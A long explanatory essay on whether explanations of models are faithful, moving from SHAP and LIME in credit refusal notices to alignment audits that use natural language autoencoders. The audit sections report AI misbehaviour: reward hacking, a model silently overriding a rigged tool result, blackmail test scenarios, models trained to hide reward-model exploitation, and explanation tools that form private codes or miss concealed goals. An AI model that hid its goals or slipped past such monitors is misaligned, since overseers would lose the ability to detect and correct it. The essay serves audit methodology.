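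The lender compares this person with a reference applicant who has no missed payments and uses 20% of the limit, for a score of 10. Changing missed payments to this person's value first raises the score from 10 to 30, and then changing card use raises it to 70. In the other order, card use raises the score from 10 to 40, and missed payments raise it to 70. Missed payments get the average of 20 and 30, or 25 points. Card use gets the average of 40 and 30, or 35 points, so it is the leading reason.

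Now suppose the reference applicant uses 60% of the limit instead of 20%. This person has 30 points and only just qualifies.

| | Reference applicant uses 20% of the limit | Reference applicant uses 60% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's score | 10 | 30 |
| Difference to explain | 60 | 40 |
| Share of missed payments | 25 | 30 |
| Share of card use | 35 | 10 |
| Leading reason | Card use | Missed payments |

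The leading reason has changed, although the model and the refused applicant are the same. Each result is accurate for the comparison that produced it. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so the applicant may never learn which comparison the lender used.

The leading reason may also be poor advice. The comparison with someone who only just qualifies puts missed payments first, but with no missed payments this applicant would still have 40 points, too many for approval. Cutting card use to 30% would reduce the score to 35, which is low enough.

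### What the law settles about the bank's procedure

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the purposes and rules of adverse action notices justify the choices in the bank's procedure. They conclude that the reference applicant should reflect the standard for approval and preferably be close to the cut-off. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and a close comparison helps applicants see where they fell short. The official interpretation also lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. The bank's procedure permits such a reference, but the researchers who proposed the procedure illustrated it with a more favourable reference, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

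This is a good argument for using a close reference, but it doesn't show that lenders must use one. The official interpretation's other example compares the refused applicant with the average for all applicants, including those the lender turned down. A close reference also doesn't guarantee a reason the applicant can use, as the card example above shows.

Shanklin and colleagues found no such support for the way Shapley values treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high card use together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation gives credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting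 late payments or inquiries would. If the card use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would solve this problem but create another. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement, but they ask a lender that uses Shapley values to justify letting the division of a joint effect decide which reasons an applicant sees. They leave other choices for later work, including how to judge the change in the score.

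### An evaluation with 3,000 refused applicants

With any method, a lender can test whether the resulting reasons are related to the model's decisions. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation, did this with Stanford researchers in the 2023 evaluation by Blattner and colleagues. Five of the seven technology companies in the wider study produced reasons for refusals, and Blattner and colleagues added four versions of open-source tools.

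Blattner and colleagues trained credit card models on real credit records from 2009 to 2017. The simpler models included a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The two complex models used hundreds of features. One was a neural network and the other was an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees. The researchers randomly selected 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10% risk of default, and treated them as refused. Each tool then picked four features as the reasons for each refusal.

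In the nearest-neighbour test, Blattner and colleagues looked for the other applicants who most closely resembled the refused one on those four features. If the features account for the refusal, the model should refuse these neighbours too. In the perturbation test, they changed the four features, in the applicant's favour where possible, and measured how far the predicted risk fell.

Three companies and one open-source tool picked the features with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most. The table compares their average results with those of the three LIME tools and of randomly chosen features.

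| | Largest positive SHAP values | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Neighbours the model would approve (low is good) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Refused applicants who would then qualify | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Neighbours the model would approve (low is good) | 9% | 18% | 27% |
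| Change in predicted risk, in percentage points | −7 | −12 | +1 |
| Refused applicants who would then qualify | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was little better than picking features at random. It did much better on the logistic regression, which is easier to approximate with a weighted sum. On that model, LIME beat SHAP when the researchers changed the features, but SHAP did better in the nearest-neighbour test. In credit too, then, which method appears more faithful depends on the test.

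The remaining two tools used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their values and ignored the sign. A high income that greatly lowered an applicant's predicted risk could therefore be listed as a reason for refusing credit. The published averages imply that, on the complex models, about 19% of these two tools' neighbours would have been approved.

#### How much the reasons overlapped

On the complex models, two tools that picked the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four features for the same applicant. Two LIME tools shared 0.3. A SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared about 0.35, calculated from the published averages, so most applicants would have received lists with no features in common from the two methods.

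Even two tools that did well in the tests differed on more than half of the features. Some of these differences would not appear in a real notice, because related features can lead to the same phrase. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the features into 14 categories, such as loan balance and severe delinquency, overlap rose to 2.25 out of four between the tools using positive SHAP values and to 1.5 between the LIME tools. However, having fewer categories also makes chance agreement more likely.

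Overlap was also low across models. For the same applicant, only 30% of the features picked by the tools using positive SHAP values were the same for the XGBoost model and the neural network. Two models can refuse the same person for different reasons, so this isn't necessarily a fault. A method that gave the same list for every model would be more worrying.

#### What the tests leave out

The nearest-neighbour test can't easily distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is merely correlated with it. People who match on one measure of late payment will probably match on others. The perturbation test partly addresses this, because Blattner and colleagues also changed the feature most closely correlated with each feature picked. In the complex models, the features with the largest positive SHAP values always had a greater effect than the features correlated with them.

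But changing all four features lowered the predicted risk by only 4 percentage points on average, and 87% of the applicants still would not have qualified. In a model with hundreds of features, an accurate list of four may explain only a small part of a refusal.

The sample is also imperfect for every model except XGBoost. Blattner and colleagues selected the applicants using the XGBoost model's predictions, so another model might have approved some of them. For those applicants, approved neighbours would not indicate a bad explanation.

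The evaluation also did not test the finished notices that applicants read. The companies did not translate their features into standard phrases, partly because the data provider had required the researchers to hide some feature names. A lender could find the right features and then choose a phrase that describes them badly. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) argues that careful grouping can make notices more consistent and informative, but the evaluation did not test this.

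#### Accurate reasons and useful advice

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average, the suggestions would have worked for 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, but for only 36% with XGBoost and 27% with the neural network. One tool reached 98% with XGBoost by suggesting an average of 235 changes per person.

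For about a third of the applicants, the suggested changes shared no features with the same company's reasons for refusal. Some reasons are accurate but impossible to act on, such as a default that will stay on file for years. A lender could make its notices more helpful by dropping such reasons, but the notices would then be less faithful to the model.

### Language models that guess the reasons

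A language model could make a notice easier to read, provided its account of what the credit model did is accurate. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested this with two models that predict default, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model. They trained both on 70% of a set of 39,239 LendingClub loans, with 24 features per loan. For 500 of the remaining loans, divided equally between correct and incorrect predictions of each kind, they compared the language models' rankings of the features with a reference ranking. The reference ranking was based on each feature's value multiplied by its weight for the logistic regression, and on SHAP for XGBoost.

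When Geng and colleagues gave the language models the reference ranking and told them to copy it, 2,999 of 3,000 answers matched it exactly. In the remaining answer, the language model changed a feature about the past two years to one about the past two months. This tested copying rather than explaining, because the language models wrote no prose and didn't have to state whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

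The results were much worse when the language models saw only the borrower's details and the predicted risk. The table shows the average share of the reference's top four features that appeared in each language model's top four. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would give about 17%.

| | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, with two worked examples | XGBoost | XGBoost, with two worked examples |
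|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Newer language models have replaced all three, but a more capable model wouldn't solve the main problem. Without the worked examples, the prompt contained nothing about how the credit model weighs its features, so a language model could only guess from what it knew about lending. A credit analyst who has learned the same things about lending might find its list sensible even if it didn't describe the credit model.

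The worked examples, which showed the reference's top four for two other borrowers, did give some information about the model. They helped more with the logistic regression, perhaps because it gives each feature the same weight for every borrower. In XGBoost, a feature's importance can depend on the borrower's other features, and two examples can show little of that dependence.

#### Why agreement with SHAP is only a proxy

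Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the reference doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For the logistic regression, the reference comes directly from the model's arithmetic, so disagreement is good evidence that a list is wrong about the model. For XGBoost, when a list disagrees with SHAP, either one could be wrong, and the researchers didn't test which by changing the features.

The reference rankings also differ from a list of reasons for refusal. For the borrower with the lowest predicted risk, the logistic regression's ranking puts an annual income of $6 million first, because it greatly reduced the predicted risk. The highest and lowest credit scores on file count as separate features, although they are four points apart in every example that Geng and colleagues print. Both can appear in the top four, though an analyst would probably treat them as one reason. Some of the language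 models' low agreement may therefore come from how Geng and colleagues defined the features.

### Prose that reverses the evidence

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) checked written explanations instead of rankings. They combined five models to predict default in a public data set of 32,581 loan applications, then averaged SHAP and LIME scores for the combined model. They gave the four highest-ranked features to phi-2, a small language model, and told it to explain the prediction in two or three sentences.

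Their audit requires the text to mention only features that phi-2 received as reasons, get the direction of each effect right, and include the most important feature. In the one case they report, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the predicted risk of default was 94%.

In phi-2's explanation, the applicant's age, income, home ownership and loan purpose all increased the risk. In the attribution scores, only home ownership increased it and the other three lowered it, so three of the explanation's four claims about direction were wrong. Pratama and Tseng write that phi-2 reversed three of the four features it received, but they also note that age was not among those four. The explanation also omitted the size of the loan, whose score was nearly three times the next largest.

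This case shows that careful instructions to a language model are not enough to prevent such errors, though a single case can't show how often they happen, and a larger model might do better. In Kamalov's study of dementia prognosis, reports by other small language models also reversed the direction of some effects. Pratama and Tseng suggest running their three checks on every text and using a fixed template when a text fails one, which seems sensible because a program can do this with little computation.

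A text that passed would still be only as faithful as the attribution scores. In this data set, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but there were only 17 features, so two random lists of ten would share about six. The two methods' rankings of the shared features were not significantly correlated, and LIME's most important feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. A researcher could check the claim about income by changing this applicant's income and rerunning the combined model.

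#### Are SHAP values unstable in credit?

Pratama and Tseng trace the error partly to unstable SHAP values. Across 100 applicants, the SHAP value for income had its more common sign only 53% of the time, which they compare to a coin flip. The figure was 59% for loan amount and 76% for loan grade, the lender's rating.

This is weak evidence of instability, because SHAP compares each applicant with a background group. Suppose a higher income always lowers the predicted risk. Applicants who earn less than the group average will tend to get a positive score for income, and those who earn more will tend to get a negative one. If about half the applicants fall on each side, the more common sign will appear about half the time, even though the effect of income never changes direction. A better test would repeat the SHAP calculation for the same applicant with different background groups.

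Pratama and Tseng found that whether an applicant had defaulted before was one of the most important features in their logistic regression, but SHAP ranked it 16th of 17 in the combined model. They think this is because the loan grade already reflects past defaults. A notice that cites the loan grade and omits the default may be faithful to the model, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it what led to the refusal. The lender would also have to explain how it arrived at the grade.

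### What credit professionals want from explanations

FinRegLab interviewed bank and financial technology executives, consumer advocates and regulators, and held working groups with other specialists. Many worried that users might not be able to tell whether a complex model relied on strong, intuitive and fair relationships between an applicant's behaviour and the risk of default. US banks have to check that the relationships in their models are "conceptually sound".

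These are reasonable demands on a credit model, but an explanation can help to check them only if it is faithful.

FinRegLab found that many lenders group features under broad, familiar phrases in their notices, both to make the notices easier to understand and to avoid revealing how their models work. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would seem reasonable for a large share of refused applicants, so an analyst who finds it reasonable has learned little about the model.

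None of these credit studies tested whether explanations that professionals approve of are more faithful. Blattner and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Pratama and Tseng compared explanations with models or with other explanations but did not ask analysts to judge them. The experiments with fraud analysts and with people acting as loan officers recorded how people responded to explanations but not whether the explanations were faithful.

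Researchers could fill this gap by building on the FinRegLab evaluation. They could show credit analysts SHAP's and LIME's lists for the same refused applicants, without revealing which method produced each list, and ask which lists they would put in a notice. The lists would have to use real feature names, some of which the companies in the evaluation never saw. If analysts approved of both methods' lists for complex models about equally often, their approval would not help a lender choose between SHAP, which did well in the tests, and LIME, which did little better than chance.

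## What the cases mean for audits of AI alignment

An alignment audit investigates an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviour, such as pursuing a goal its developers did not choose. Auditors question the model, put it in simulated situations, search its training data or examine its activations. Anthropic published one with its language model Claude Opus 4.6. It covered the model's capacity for sabotage, reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing it as intended) and evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested).

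Auditors can use explanations to decide what to look for, and also as evidence for the audit's conclusion. A wrong explanation does much more harm if it leads a company to release an unsafe model than if it only wastes some of an auditor's time.

Like the radiologist with the heat map, auditors know in advance what a sensible explanation would look like. If a model has cheated on a task, an explanation that mentions misleading the grader will seem right to them. But another language model could write that explanation without any information about how the first model works, just as language models in the credit study listed reasons for a prediction without knowing how the credit model weighed its features.

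Later tests on the patient can at least show whether a radiologist's diagnosis was right. An auditor's conclusion is harder to check because it is about the model itself, and nobody has an independent record of a real model's goals to compare it with.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

NLAs are a good test case because auditors have used them on real models and other researchers have examined them closely. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and produces text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text.

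Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two parts together to reduce the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (the reconstructor's average squared error) / (the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

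Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Claude saw the passages but not the activations. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's answer when given the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation when given Claude's answer. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

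Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbaliser for texts that the reconstructor could use. A penalty for moving away from the warm-start style helped keep the text readable.

During the warm start, the verbaliser learns what a plausible explanation looks like, much like a heat-map method trained to imitate radiologists' outlines. Later training ties the text to the activation, but only by rewarding text that helps to rebuild the activation.

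### NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's text had described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the description appeared before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

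Finding the faulty examples is good support for the NLA's lead, because the search could have found nothing. It supports the suspected cause more strongly than it supports the claim that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Retraining the model without those examples would test the cause directly.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA's text, the model had computed the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

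The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show what the mentions of deception meant. An auditor who expected to find deception could easily have quoted those mentions as proof.

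#### Measuring evaluation awareness

One of Anthropic's tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In a run where Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned a test, the NLA's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the activations of 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of being tested if a grading model found it in any of the 50 resulting texts. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that 16% of transcripts showed awareness in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming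 problems, and less than 1% in real conversations with users.

These figures are useful for comparing situations, but they are not the model's estimates of the chance that it is being tested. They also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in 1,000, independently each time, then checking 50 texts per transcript would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as showing awareness. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than this for ordinary text.

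The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the part of a long response where the model mentioned its suspicion.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested an NLA's text by experiment. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

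The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activation at the line break. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit". It switched to the new rhyme about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

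The experiment shows that activity at the line break can affect the rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the NLA's text described a plan. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may only have made that word more likely. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown that researchers can steer a model with directions that an SAE has hardly learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, but not in Opus 4.6.

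A second experiment avoided the problem with the word "mouse". The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers would earn a penalty, and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction.

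The random push is a valuable control, and the edit changed the answer without naming it. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public version.

### How much of the text is true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations into separate claims and compare each with the passage the model was processing. About 64% of claims about the theme were true of the passage, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

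True claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the amount of damage varied too much to identify individual false claims. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

#### An NLA that started with false statements

In another experiment from 2026, researchers trained NLAs on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. One NLA had a normal warm start. For another, they told Claude to write false statements related to each passage.

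| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after all training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the passage after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the passage after all training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with false statements reached almost the same FVE as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims about the passage were false. A high FVE therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is true. The normal NLA's claims even became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

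The percentages measure whether claims are true of the passage, as judged by Claude Opus 4.8, which could give partial credit, and not whether they are true of the model's computation. The two can differ. In the Russian case, nothing in the English prompt established that the user spoke Russian, yet the NLA's description led researchers to a real fault. A claim could also be true of the passage but describe something the model ignored.

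False text may work because it contains a few true words. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when told to make every statement false. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67.

Training did remove some irrelevant text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start example, it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it could not help tell them apart. A false statement that changes with the passage can help distinguish activations, so nothing in training favors removing it.

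The experiment used one small, fairly old model and only 20,000 documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA made true claims far more often, so the experiment's percentages do not apply to the largest models. But that NLA's FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is another reason not to use FVE to measure truth.

#### Can the reconstructor detect a false claim?

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims from a published NLA for a model of the same size. The test replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This figure is a lower bound, because even when a topic was known to be in the activation, a control detected it only 28% of the time.

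*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to choose between competing accounts of an activation. It chose the right account over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed by one false claim, it chose correctly in only 60.2% of 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it may have done no better than chance.

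Denamganaï treated the NLA's own text as correct, although such texts often contain false claims. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false accounts, which would make a poor result more likely. The study also tested only claims about the conversation, not claims about what the model was doing.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories. A second, separately trained reconstructor could not use most of the coded wording. The larger NLAs show little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their NLAs' texts and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

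### Identifying a state without explaining it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that more accurate reconstruction would not solve the underlying problem, because a text can contain enough information to identify an internal state while being wrong about what the state does.

An NLA text might have two parts. The first describes a state that is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, removing the second will not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

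Šekrst and Geld's most important example is evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the NLA measure of it was higher in tests than in real use, usually fell when they made the tests more realistic, and changed as expected when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial wording or the format of a benchmark could produce the same results, so calling it a belief about being in a test goes further than the evidence.

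This criticism is right about the reconstruction score and mostly right about the three experiments. But the push makes an explanation based only on formatting less likely, because the researchers derived its direction by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. The push could still have introduced the general idea of testing without changing any belief.

Auditors could separate format from awareness by varying a prompt's format independently of whether it is a test. A student might paste a real exam question into a chat, which looks like a benchmark but is ordinary use. A developer could also build a test that looks like an ordinary request. If the NLA's text mentioned tests mainly when the format looked artificial, it would be poor evidence that the model was aware of being tested.

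#### What Anthropic does in practice

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They read the texts for themes instead of specific claims, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and confirm findings by other methods. In the language and calculation cases, the idea came from the NLA and other evidence supported it.

Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best when researchers can check an explanation by other means, which is when auditors need it least. Researchers can check an explanation of a language error against the training data, but they can't look up whether a model has a hidden goal. Reading for themes doesn't solve this, because the verbaliser has the same tendencies at every token, so a theme may recur only because the verbaliser keeps making the same mistake.

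Claims about hidden goals can still be tested, at least in part. Suppose an NLA's text suggests that a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Auditors can't observe the recognition, but they can suppress the corresponding activity and see whether the model behaves worse. This would test the part of the claim that matters most for safety, even if the word "recognised" remained open to dispute.

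### Auditing models with a planted flaw

Researchers can test whether explanations help auditors by using model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given flaws. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing its flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

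SAEs helped auditors in this game, but perhaps not by revealing the model's reasoning. In a later study, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model organism's own training data but failed with one trained without the invented documents that had taught the model about reward-model errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have worked as a complicated search tool for those documents.

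In a repeat of the game, the NLAs and SAEs were trained on general text. An auditing agent, a language model that runs the investigation, had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the model's training data, agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without NLAs, even those with other interpretability tools.

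The NLA's texts sometimes described a habit as a known bias of reward models, which gave the agent the connection it needed, but the texts did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. The SAE's features, such as one for chocolate in recipes, often looked informative too, but they did not lead agents to the common cause.

Two choices may have favoured the NLAs. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against their own judgements of 22 reports before grading the rest.

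The results also show that an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an NLA audit detects 15% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to 46%.

#### When informative output does not help

AuditBench contains 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or deferring to users who are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the models with example conversations or documents that described it, then trained the models not to disclose it. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if at least one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

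| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and free text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to the model's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| Chat and a push towards honesty in the model's activations | 22.3% |

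The best tools only changed how the agent prompted the model. Tools that used the model's internals helped with some organisms, mainly those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. For organisms given the stronger training, these tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

Some results resemble the gap between the fraud analysts' ratings and their performance. One model organism cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that passed only the given tests. The SAE produced directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, SAE features about AI regulation did help agents, who found a model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone.

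A plausible explanation can harm an audit. The push towards honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time on these false leads. Auditors hope to find confessions, so a confession needs a control as much as a convincing heat map does.

Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, and an agent that gets the flaw right on its tenth guess isn't penalized for the nine wrong ones. The success rates therefore don't show how often a tool would lead auditors to report a flaw in a model that has none.

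### How far model organisms resemble real models

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, from which simple tools can identify the subject. A goal that developed gradually over ordinary training might leave no such trace.

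In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools found the quirk still varied greatly with the method. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is more realistic, often made it harder to find. Quirks that a model had learned from the answers of another model that had them were usually much harder still.

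A tool's success can also depend on how openly the model shows its flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted gender or racial bias. Auditors who could only question the models succeeded more often when the models put the bias into words, with a correlation of 0.79. This result gives little assurance that questioning would expose a flaw that a model is hiding.

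Comparing a model with an earlier version can help auditors. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They applied NLAs to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. Auditors can use this method only if they have a version from before the flaw developed.

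#### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary responses instead of planting flaws, then changed the prompts to find out what affected it. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

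They then asked another language model to predict whether such changes would affect the behaviour. It always received the original exchange, and in some versions of the test it could also use NLAs, SAEs or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of these tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predicting model.

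The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, so it looked informative. But NLAs stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect. The predictor had to infer causes from concepts that appeared together, as a biologist might infer gene regulation from attention weights.

This is strong evidence against relying on NLA text to explain everyday behaviour, though not against every use in an audit. The predictor could already see the prompt and the response, which often contain the best clues. The study did not test hidden goals, where the exchange may contain no clues. It also excluded experiments on the model's internals, because these could reveal the answer the predictor was supposed to work out.

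### What an audit report should state

An audit report should state five things about each explanation it relies on: the behaviour explained, a prediction that could have failed, the intervention, the control and how the auditors chose their examples. Suppose auditors conclude that a model refrained from blackmail because it recognised a test. Their report could contain an entry like this, with invented figures:

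| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Behaviour explained** | The model blackmailed the engineer in 2 of 200 runs of this scenario. |
| **Prediction that could have failed** | Suppressing the activity linked to tests will raise this to at least 20 of 200. We recorded this figure before the experiment. |
| **Intervention** | We pushed the activations in one layer away from test awareness. The model blackmailed the engineer in 31 of 200 runs. |
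| **Control** | We repeated the experiment with ten random pushes of the same size. The highest result was 5 of 200. |
| **Choice of examples** | We ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of the original 200 runs and published all the texts. |

A description of the behaviour being explained has to include the comparison that the explanation is about. The main reason for refusing someone credit can depend on which applicant they are compared with. Likewise, the explanation of why a model behaved well in a test may change if auditors compare the test with a more realistic version instead of with real use.

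The prediction should be precise enough for a result to refute it. In the dementia study, Kamalov set in advance how far a restored scan had to change the estimate. The claim that "the model has thoughts about tests" is much harder to refute than a prediction of how many times the model will attempt blackmail.

Auditors should test an explanation by changing what it identifies and measuring the behaviour it is supposed to explain. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the markers on X-rays and found that the COVID-19 networks' output changed. Such a test can go wrong, as in the Geneformer study, where some of the attention heads that Kendiukhov switched off probably came too late in the model to affect the score. If auditors can't intervene, they should label the claim a hypothesis, as Šekrst and Geld propose. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to separate text that identifies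 a state from text about its purpose, and to give the NLA's error rate on claims that people can check.

**The control** should show what the same procedure produces when the explanation is false. The fixed average picture served a similar purpose in the study of pneumonia heat maps. Auditors could judge decoys, such as texts from an NLA that started with false statements, and count how often the decoys convince them. They should also run the whole audit on models without the planted flaw to measure false alarms.

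**The choice of examples** matters because an NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, and running it on a whole long transcript takes too much compute. Auditors have to decide where to look, and with enough text, someone who expects deception will probably find a mention of it. Most of the genomics papers showed only a few successes, and the melanoma study left out the model's mistakes. An audit report should give the number of texts the auditors read, the rule they used to select them, and the cases where the explanation failed.
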